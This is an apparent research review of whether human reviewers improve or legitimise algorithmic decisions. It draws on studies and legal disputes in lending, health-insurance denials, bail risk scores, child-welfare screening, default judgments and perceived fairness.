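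Neither version of the second phase would count as meaningful review under a draft law that Utah published in November. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output for the individual patient before the patient received it, and have the authority to change or reject it. Sampling and checking afterwards would not qualify, nor would review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time or information to judge them. AI without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state that includes regular audits. Those audits could show how patients fare without a clinician's sign-off if the state collects their outcomes and compares them with outcomes for patients whose renewals a clinician checked first.

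## Does human review improve lending and insurance decisions?

Human review can improve lending decisions when the loan officer learns something that is not in the model's data, but the gains in field studies are small or uneven. In insurance, there are lawsuits and new laws about human review, but almost no evidence on whether it makes decisions more accurate. Lawmakers also expect reviewers to prevent discrimination, but reviewers in a large European experiment did not prevent it.

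### Reviewing a biased model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much of it to pay back.

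The team then trained models to predict who would perform well or repay the most. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 with a fair AI and 477 with a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

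The overseers did not follow the AI very often, and they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The centre reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024).

Even so, the advice had some effect on whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could still see each applicant's nationality when the model ignored it.

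Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, but those with AI earned no more than those without it. Overriding the AI therefore lowered their accuracy without preventing discrimination. But the experiment gave them little chance to do better, because they had the same facts as the model and could not question the applicants. They were also paid for picking high performers, not for treating people equally. In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that rewards its loan officers only for profitable loans might see similar results.

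A reviewer can also introduce discrimination that the model did not have. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the most troubling case is when the model would approve an applicant, with some uncertainty, and the lender overrides it to refuse. If such refusals fall mostly on a protected group, its members would be better off with the model alone. The paper describes what could happen, but *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* found something similar in a lender's records. Loan officers put less effort into reviewing applicants of lower socioeconomic status and rejected them more often. When the officers' workload rose, they became even more likely to reject these applicants quickly, and to accept applicants of very high status without careful review.

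### People against automated underwriting

An American car-loan company randomly assigned applications to either a human underwriter or software that did all the underwriting. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared the results for 140,000 loans. In relative terms, the software's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. An early draft, *Human vs. Machine*, gave the default rate for human underwriters as 23.5%, so the software's rate was about 1.6 percentage points lower. Both methods produced about the same number of loans, which suggests that the software did not do better simply by rejecting more people, though the data did not include rejected applications.

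Human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. This counts against the common argument that difficult borrowers need a human underwriter, though the underwriters' incentives may partly explain the result. They earned commission and had to outbid other lenders for each loan, and they charged lower interest than the software did. They also approved a cluster of loans just below the size that triggered the company's restrictions on high-risk borrowers. In that cluster, their loans were 40.2% more likely than the software's to default within three years.

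This experiment compared decisions made by humans alone with decisions made by AI alone, so it did not test human review of AI decisions. An underwriter who could see the software's decision might have done better than either. The result still matters for how lenders use human reviewers, who often get the difficult cases. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes German banks whose systems label applications green for approval, red for rejection, or yellow for review by a risk analyst. Most of these systems still use fixed rules rather than AI.

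### What loan officers know

HIIG gives an example of what an analyst can add. A business adviser assumed that the bank could not offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually. The standard process did not take into account that the parents' low income was temporary. Analysts may not keep this advantage, since a bank could add parental leave to its model.

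*The Power of Disagreement* provides the best evidence that reviewers can improve on a lending algorithm. In this field experiment, people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Evaluators made their best corrections when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other, as when a model recommends refusal although most of the factors it highlights count in the applicant's favour. Showing evaluators the reasons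 barely changed how often they disagreed, but it made their disagreements more accurate, which raised the ratio of catch rate to false override rate.

Having people and the model work together also reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports a related experiment with an Asian microloan company. Evaluators did better, and showed less gender bias, when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. Participants in the European experiment also saw explanations, but only of the few facts the model had used. Explanations may help more when the reviewer has other information to compare them with. Lu also argues that banks, which already validate their models, should regularly check how overrides affect both wrongful rejections and defaults.

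In other settings, discretion helped with only some borrowers. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 suppliers that sell goods on credit and use a model to set each customer's credit limit. A random half of the suppliers received a slider for adjusting the model's recommendation. Those suppliers ended up with customers who paid better and had better credit scores. But the improvement came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor social media, about which the model presumably had the least information. When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks, though they also won more orders. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model's recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

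*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 small-business loans from a Chinese lender. The lender's AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision. The average loan made a profit of 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the AI. However, the officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

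The estimate depends on generous assumptions. Officers approved credit limits 27% higher on average than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. They could not measure the officers' effect on defaults, because the lender nearly always recovered its money. Its methods can include contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, so profit is a poor guide to whether the larger loans were good for borrowers.

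The officers' notes record details from the interviews, such as whether the family would support the borrower, the business's prospects, and the reasons for a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash. Using this information was associated with a gain in profit of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent. Signs of a conflict of interest, such as sharing a hometown with the borrower or trailing colleagues in the number of loans approved, were associated with a loss of about 0.6% to 1%. Officers also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays. These are correlations, but they suggest that a lender could lose more through badly designed incentives than it gains from the interviews.

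Human review can benefit the lender while raising costs for borrowers. *Second Opinions* examines LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for checks by staff. These borrowers paid higher interest than unchecked borrowers with identical recorded profiles. The increases helped predict who would default, so staff had noticed real risks that the AI had missed. The study also suggests that staff may have raised rates out of caution, in which case some reliable borrowers paid more because their files were reviewed.

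### From algorithm to appeal in health insurance

American health insurers decide many cases before treatment, when a doctor requests prior authorisation, and others afterwards, when a claim arrives. Software typically compares requests with the insurer's rules and approves the straightforward ones. The rest go to the insurer's nurses or doctors, who can approve a request, ask for more records or deny it as not medically necessary. Patients can appeal to the insurer and then, in most plans, to an independent reviewer. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reports that 84% of health insurers in one survey used AI or machine learning, most of them for this kind of decision.

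In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to flag claims where the procedure did not match the diagnosis. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Patients later sued Cigna, alleging that its doctors signed denials without reading the files.

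Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because it applied to common, low-cost procedures that patients had already received. If so, doctors may have had little to judge, which would explain the speed of their reviews. But their signatures would then have added little, and a patient with an unusual reason for the procedure would have had to raise it on appeal.

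The other dispute is about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) traces the case, which began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions to cut off payment for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It says the predictions only help staff and families plan care, and that its medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria.

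In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to pursue the contract claims, which rest on the company's promise that clinicians would make the decisions. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that the plaintiffs have since forced the company to hand over internal information. This doesn't establish that the allegations are true, but the case could produce rare evidence of how often an insurer's reviewers departed from an algorithm's predictions.

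### What a 90% reversal rate means

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that patients who appealed denials involving the tool won 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. News stories and social media posts often report the 90% figure as the tool's error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 requests, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them (90%) win. If every appeal was decided correctly, 180 of the appealed denials were wrong. The 99,800 denials that no one appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases, or with a doctor willing to help, are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the overall error rate would be below 90%. But many patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or not know that they can.

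A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have sent records that were missing the first time, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth contesting. A low reversal rate would not be reassuring if the people hearing appeals relied on the same software. Nobody appeals against an approval, so reversal rates cannot show how often an insurer pays for unnecessary treatment.

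Even an accurate error rate for denials would not show whether the errors came from the software or the medical reviewer. Finding out would require a record of what the software recommended and what the reviewer changed, along with independent doctors' assessments of a random sample of both.

### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, must make the decision and consider the patient's own medical history.

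Similar federal rules cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. These plans must consider each patient's circumstances, and a doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. The federal Medicare agency has said plans may use algorithms to help make these decisions if they follow the rules. Otherwise, federal guidance on insurers' use of AI has been relatively sparse, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

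By April 2026, nine states had laws on the use of AI in coverage decisions, according to a count by the health-policy organisation KFF, cited by Digital Health Insights. Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare* distinguishes between laws that stop insurers from using AI as the only basis for a denial and laws that require a licensed physician to make the final decision. Some of the physician laws do not mention AI.

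Both kinds of law may have little effect if a signature is enough to comply. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on AI decisions without specifying what that means. Cigna's doctors signed the PxDx denials after spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's law is stronger because it requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, which would be hard to do that quickly, but a regulator would need the insurer's records to check whether the clinician had done so.

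State laws also do not cover many patients, because a federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, generally prevents states from regulating plans in which the employer pays the claims itself. Becker's Payer Issues' *Federal vs. state AI rules* notes that ERISA still requires a "full and fair" review of claims. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that the Trump administration has also proposed that Congress override many state AI laws.

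In an article that Monahan reviews, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva proposes regulating the software itself. States would require vendors to validate a coverage algorithm before selling it and to monitor it afterwards, much as regulators treat high-risk medical devices. Oliva argues that this is more likely to survive a challenge under ERISA because it regulates a product rather than a benefit plan. The proposal would also produce evidence about the algorithm's accuracy, which requiring a doctor's signature does not.

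There is no good evidence yet that clinician-review laws change how often insurers deny care, or which patients they refuse. Researchers could test this by comparing denials in California before and after its law took effect in January 2025, using employer-funded plans that the law does not cover as a control group. An insurer might apply the same procedures to both kinds of plan, which would hide some of the effect. Researchers would also need doctors to judge a sample of the decisions, because a fall in denials could mean that reviewers were catching more mistakes or approving more unnecessary treatment.

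## Do judges and caseworkers improve on risk scores?

Judges often override risk scores. In one American city, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But in a randomised trial in Wisconsin, always following the score's recommendation would have produced more errors than leaving the decision to the judge. Both results can be true because the two studies tested different tools and made different comparisons.

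### The Public Safety Assessment

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score for that decision, developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender.

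The PSA produces three scores. Two rate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The PSA is AI only in a broad sense. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its weights seem to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

Each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release on a promise to return to court or cash bail. The scores mean the same thing everywhere, but the recommendation depends on how much risk local officials will accept, so two counties could give opposite recommendations for the same person.

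### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's record, job or family. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) and cash bail.

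*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA printout and 75.5% with it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the figure for judges who saw the PSA.) The PSA slightly changed which defendants had to pay cash bail but not the share who did, which was about a quarter either way.

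To tell whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to count errors. They treated a signature bond as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly because of selective labels, but random assignment partly solves this problem.

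Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and 700 in each would behave well if released. The researchers don't know this number, but it should be about the same in both groups. Suppose also that judges without the PSA release 560 of these people and needlessly require cash bail from the other 140, while judges with the PSA release 580 and needlessly require it from 120. The difference is 20 whatever the true total is. The researchers can therefore measure how much the PSA changed the number of errors, but not the number itself.

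The PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error, whether the outcome was missing court, a new crime or a new violent crime. The same was true for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but court staff had calculated it for everyone, so the researchers could work out a range for how it would have performed. Following every recommendation would have led to significantly more needless cash bail, and significantly more errors overall when the outcome was violent crime. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25%. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same inputs.

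This way of counting errors penalizes any cautious rule. Only about 5% of the defendants went on to commit a new violent crime, so releasing everyone would have been right roughly 95% of the time. A rule that requires cash bail from more than a third of defendants will have a higher error rate than that, however well it ranks them by risk.

Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore also varied the weight given to each error. For violent crime, the judges were clearly better than the PSA when a needless cash bail was counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better only when a needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weight they tried. These results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers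 present them as an illustration of their method rather than a conclusive finding.

### The Utah trial

A second trial tested the PSA on judges who had much less information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of any criminal record search the judge chose to run and, for a randomly chosen half of defendants, the PSA.

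In Utah, judges were much harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants. Judges who did not see the PSA released 18% of defendants without cash bail, and judges who did see it released 24%. With so many cases, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The PSA made judges more lenient, but they still required cash bail from most of the people it recommended releasing.

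It is harder to say whether the decisions improved. The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as correct if the person would have offended on release, but bail may not have prevented the offence. Imai and colleagues therefore divide defendants into four groups:

- "safe" defendants would not be rearrested under either decision;
- "preventable" cases would be rearrested only if released without cash bail;
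- "backlash" cases would be rearrested only if the judge required cash bail;
- "hopeless" cases would be rearrested either way.

Requiring cash bail makes sense mainly for the preventable group, but nobody can tell for certain who belongs to it, because each person receives only one decision. The researchers instead estimated whether the PSA helped under many assumptions about how bad crime, bail and needless harshness are. In general, the more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked. Under other assumptions, the answer was unclear. The trial therefore gives no single figure for accuracy, and a court that wanted one would first have to decide how bad it is to jail someone needlessly.

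The Utah figures are also weak evidence that judges noticed things the PSA did not capture. Among people whose PSA result favoured release and whose judges had not seen it, 9.8% of those the judge released were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0% of those the judge required to pay. Judges may have spotted the riskier people from the officer's statement. But time in jail may also have made rearrest more likely, so the comparison doesn't prove that they did.

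### When judges overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides of a risk tool's recommendations in 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city had developed the tool itself and updated it several times. The judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases.

A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers do. Such overrides reflect a difference in policy rather than her skill at predicting behaviour. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If more of the defendants she released missed court or faced a new arrest than under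 the algorithm, her discretion had made the decisions less accurate.

The 80% of people the algorithm would release would include some whom the judge had jailed. To estimate how those people would have behaved if released, the researchers relied, like Kleinberg and colleagues, on near-random assignment to judges who differed in leniency. They extended the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to the point where the court would have released everyone below a given score.

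On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that nearly 70% of all judges would have improved their results by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

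In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar politics and experience. These explanations are tentative because there were only 62 judges.

Angelova and colleagues found that their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones. This makes it difficult to let only those judges override the algorithm.

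### How both findings can hold

The most important difference between the studies is that the Dane County researchers tested a recommendation, including the county's choice of how many people should pay cash bail. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. If the Dane County formula had recommended cash bail for only a quarter of defendants, as the judges did, the PSA might have done as well as the judges.

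The tools and the judges' information also differed. The city built its tool from data on its own defendants, while the PSA uses the same weights everywhere. Using the same weights everywhere is a reason for the kind of warning about local validation that the Wisconsin court required in *Loomis*. Dane County's judges held a live hearing at which lawyers could add information. The city's judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had less chance to learn anything useful that the algorithm had not used.

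The studies also measured different outcomes. Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant who paid bail as released, whereas the Dane County study counted such a defendant under cash bail.

Each study measures something the other leaves out. All the judges in the city had the algorithm, so that study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. The Dane County trial can show whether the PSA helped, but not how skill varied from one judge to another. Both results could occur in the same court, because a score that predicts better than most judges will not improve their decisions if they ignore it whenever they disagree.

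Research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review suggests dividing cases between judges and an algorithm. Rambachan used the same bail data as Kleinberg and colleagues and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where those errors occurred gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Letting it decide every case gave ambiguous results that depended on how one weighed jail against crime.

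### Frequent overrides, but not indifference

In experiments with planted errors, doctors often accepted wrong suggestions. The evidence so far suggests that judges behave differently. The table shows how often judges departed from recommendations they had seen.

| Court | All recommendations overridden | Recommendations to release overridden | Recommendations for cash bail or detention overridden |
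|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 24% | 11% | 48% |
| Utah | 52% | 72% | 16% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 18% | 12% | 54% |

In Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city, judges mostly accepted advice to release people and rejected about half of the advice to be strict. Utah's judges did the reverse. Neither pattern looks like blind deference, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in their review. In one laboratory experiment they describe, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But frequent overrides are not evidence of careful review, as the results from the mid-Atlantic city show.

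In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac's study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also summarise, found that judges often departed from the tool's advice, and that the offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when. Departures linked to race meant longer sentences for Black offenders, while those linked to the other characteristics were more lenient. The tool's influence declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were becoming dependent on it.

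Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, and they left out punishment and deterrence, which sentencing judges may also consider.

Judges can override a tool often and still respond to its advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky that separated the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that they not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated risk. If judges used the tool only for information,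 the recommendation should have made no difference.

Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%. Some of the increase may have come from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that they had previously considered it in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without an algorithm.

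Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the same fear of blame leads judges to follow advice to detain. The Kentucky results fit this explanation, but judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction from the state or as a sign of what other judges considered normal.

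The people who choose the risk-score cut-off for a recommendation influence who goes to jail, even where judges are free to ignore the recommendation.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer the child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home. Staff must investigate reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

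For a time, a technical fault made the tool calculate some of its inputs incorrectly, so some families received the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen, and found that call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The screeners had the caller's account and could look at the family's history, so they had reason to doubt a score that did not fit. This is some of the best field evidence that reviewers can catch a malfunction, but it does not show that they improve on the tool when it works properly.

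The later dispute was about race. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that if the tool alone had decided which cases to investigate, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. County officials objected that the first figure was hypothetical, because the county had never let the tool decide by itself.

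The objection is accurate, but it would apply to almost any comparison with AI alone where the law or the agency requires a person to decide. A stronger reason for caution is that staff could narrow the gap without choosing the right families. Checking their choices against the outcome the tool predicts would not resolve this, because removing a child is also a decision by the authorities and may itself be biased.

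### Checking documents instead of predicting behaviour

Courts also make many decisions that depend on what is in a file, not on what someone will do next. If a company sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a contest. The court should still check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants in Los Angeles respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, and that the court's attorneys have about four minutes to check each request.

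The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, the court should have refused because of a major defect, such as missing essential evidence or a claim that was too old. In another 10%, it should have awarded less because of inconsistencies, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first.

The researchers then built an assistant, based on the language model GPT-4.1, that checks seven legal requirements. For each one, it searches the file, extracts relevant quotations and tables, confirms that they appear in the original documents, and recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied. The reviewer can open the cited page. To test the assistant, they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without it.

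Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The biggest gains came on tasks that involved searching many pages for a fact. For example, accuracy in checking the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%.

Unlike most of the court studies, this one allows a direct comparison with the AI alone. Averaged across the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88.4% for students alone, 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for students with the assistant. At 92.7% accuracy the break-even ratio is nearly 13, and the students seem to have narrowly exceeded it. They caught most of the assistant's errors, though they also accepted some that students without it would have avoided. Worledge and colleagues did not find the small gain over the assistant alone statistically significant.

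A student who doubts a payment date can look it up, but a judge who doubts a risk score cannot look up whether the defendant will come back to court. This probably explains much of the difference. But the benefit to debtors is less certain than the overall accuracy suggests. Eleven of the reviews involved a defect serious enough to defeat the claim, and students caught eight of these without the assistant and nine with it. Much of the improvement came from students no longer rejecting valid claims.

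The students also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which may have helped even those without the assistant. Court attorneys have more experience but less than half as much time per case, and the study did not test whether they would still open the cited pages when working that fast.

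## Does human review build trust, and is the trust deserved?

Human review can make people accept an AI system's decisions without making those decisions better. In experiments about courts, people thought a decision a judge made with an AI's help was as fair as a purely human one, even if the judge reviewed the case only briefly. A doctor's supervision did not reassure people about an AI's medical advice in the same way, and an experiment on loans found no sign that human oversight made the process seem fairer.

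### The same decision from a human, an AI or both

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, first tested an AI judge working alone. They had 1,710 Americans read about a man who was denied a camera refund, release on bail or a shorter sentence. The text described the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm, as highly competent, but participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points, roughly a third of a standard deviation.

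*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, in which the decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. The judge's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar on the research, and brief review was enough to close the gap.

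A judge's involvement closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because it reassures only people who already trust judges.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people answers to patients' questions on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had checked it, but the researchers attributed the same answers to a physician, an AI, or both together. In the first study, with 1,050 people, participants rated the physician's advice as more reliable than the AI's by 0.28 standard deviations, and more reliable than the joint advice by 0.29. Saying that a physician was involved therefore did not make the AI's advice seem more reliable. A second study, with 1,230 people in Britain, found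 the same pattern.

In-Mind cites this research as evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but the results show no such benefit. They may differ from the results of the court experiments because of who seemed to be in charge. The judge had the final say, whereas the second medical study described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted a human and an AI together more when assured that the human would still make the decisions.

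AI can also reduce trust in the doctor who uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if their description mentioned using AI, even for administrative work. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* summarizes other medical experiments that found no such effect.

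There is less evidence on credit. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 267 people judged a loan-approval process. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

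*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a city's search for illegal holiday rentals, found a more favourable result. Its 223 participants thought a human and an AI together were more able and more benevolent than an AI alone. Higher perceived ability was associated with higher ratings of fairness.

### Trusting a decision, trusting an institution and using a system

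The word "trust" covers different measures in these experiments. A patient may think a piece of advice unreliable and still want to try the service that produced it. Reis and colleagues found that people were less willing to follow advice if they believed AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when the researchers offered a link to the (fictitious) platform, 18.5% saved it after reading advice attributed to AI, 19.3% after advice attributed to a physician, and 22.9% after advice attributed to both. Chance could explain all of these differences. A hospital's conclusion about whether patients mind the AI might therefore depend on whether it counted sign-ups or how many patients followed the advice.

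Trust in an institution is another kind of trust. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked participants how much they trusted legal authorities, but only before they read about the case, so the answers cannot show whether an AI judge would damage that trust. This matters because people obey the law partly out of a belief that its procedures are fair. Willingness to use a system matters less in court than in lending, since a borrower who distrusts the process can often go elsewhere and a defendant cannot.

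### What a hearing or an explanation adds

Some versions of the robot-court experiments gave John a hearing. When the judge was an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it. Some versions described the reasoning as a flowchart that anyone could follow. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30.

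A hearing and clear reasoning improved the perceived fairness of human and AI judges about equally, so offering both features with either kind of judge would not close the gap between them. But the two gains add up to about 0.58 points, which is the size of the gap. People would therefore consider an AI judge that offers a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offers neither. That comparison is realistic wherever human judges have no time for hearings and so decide from the file.

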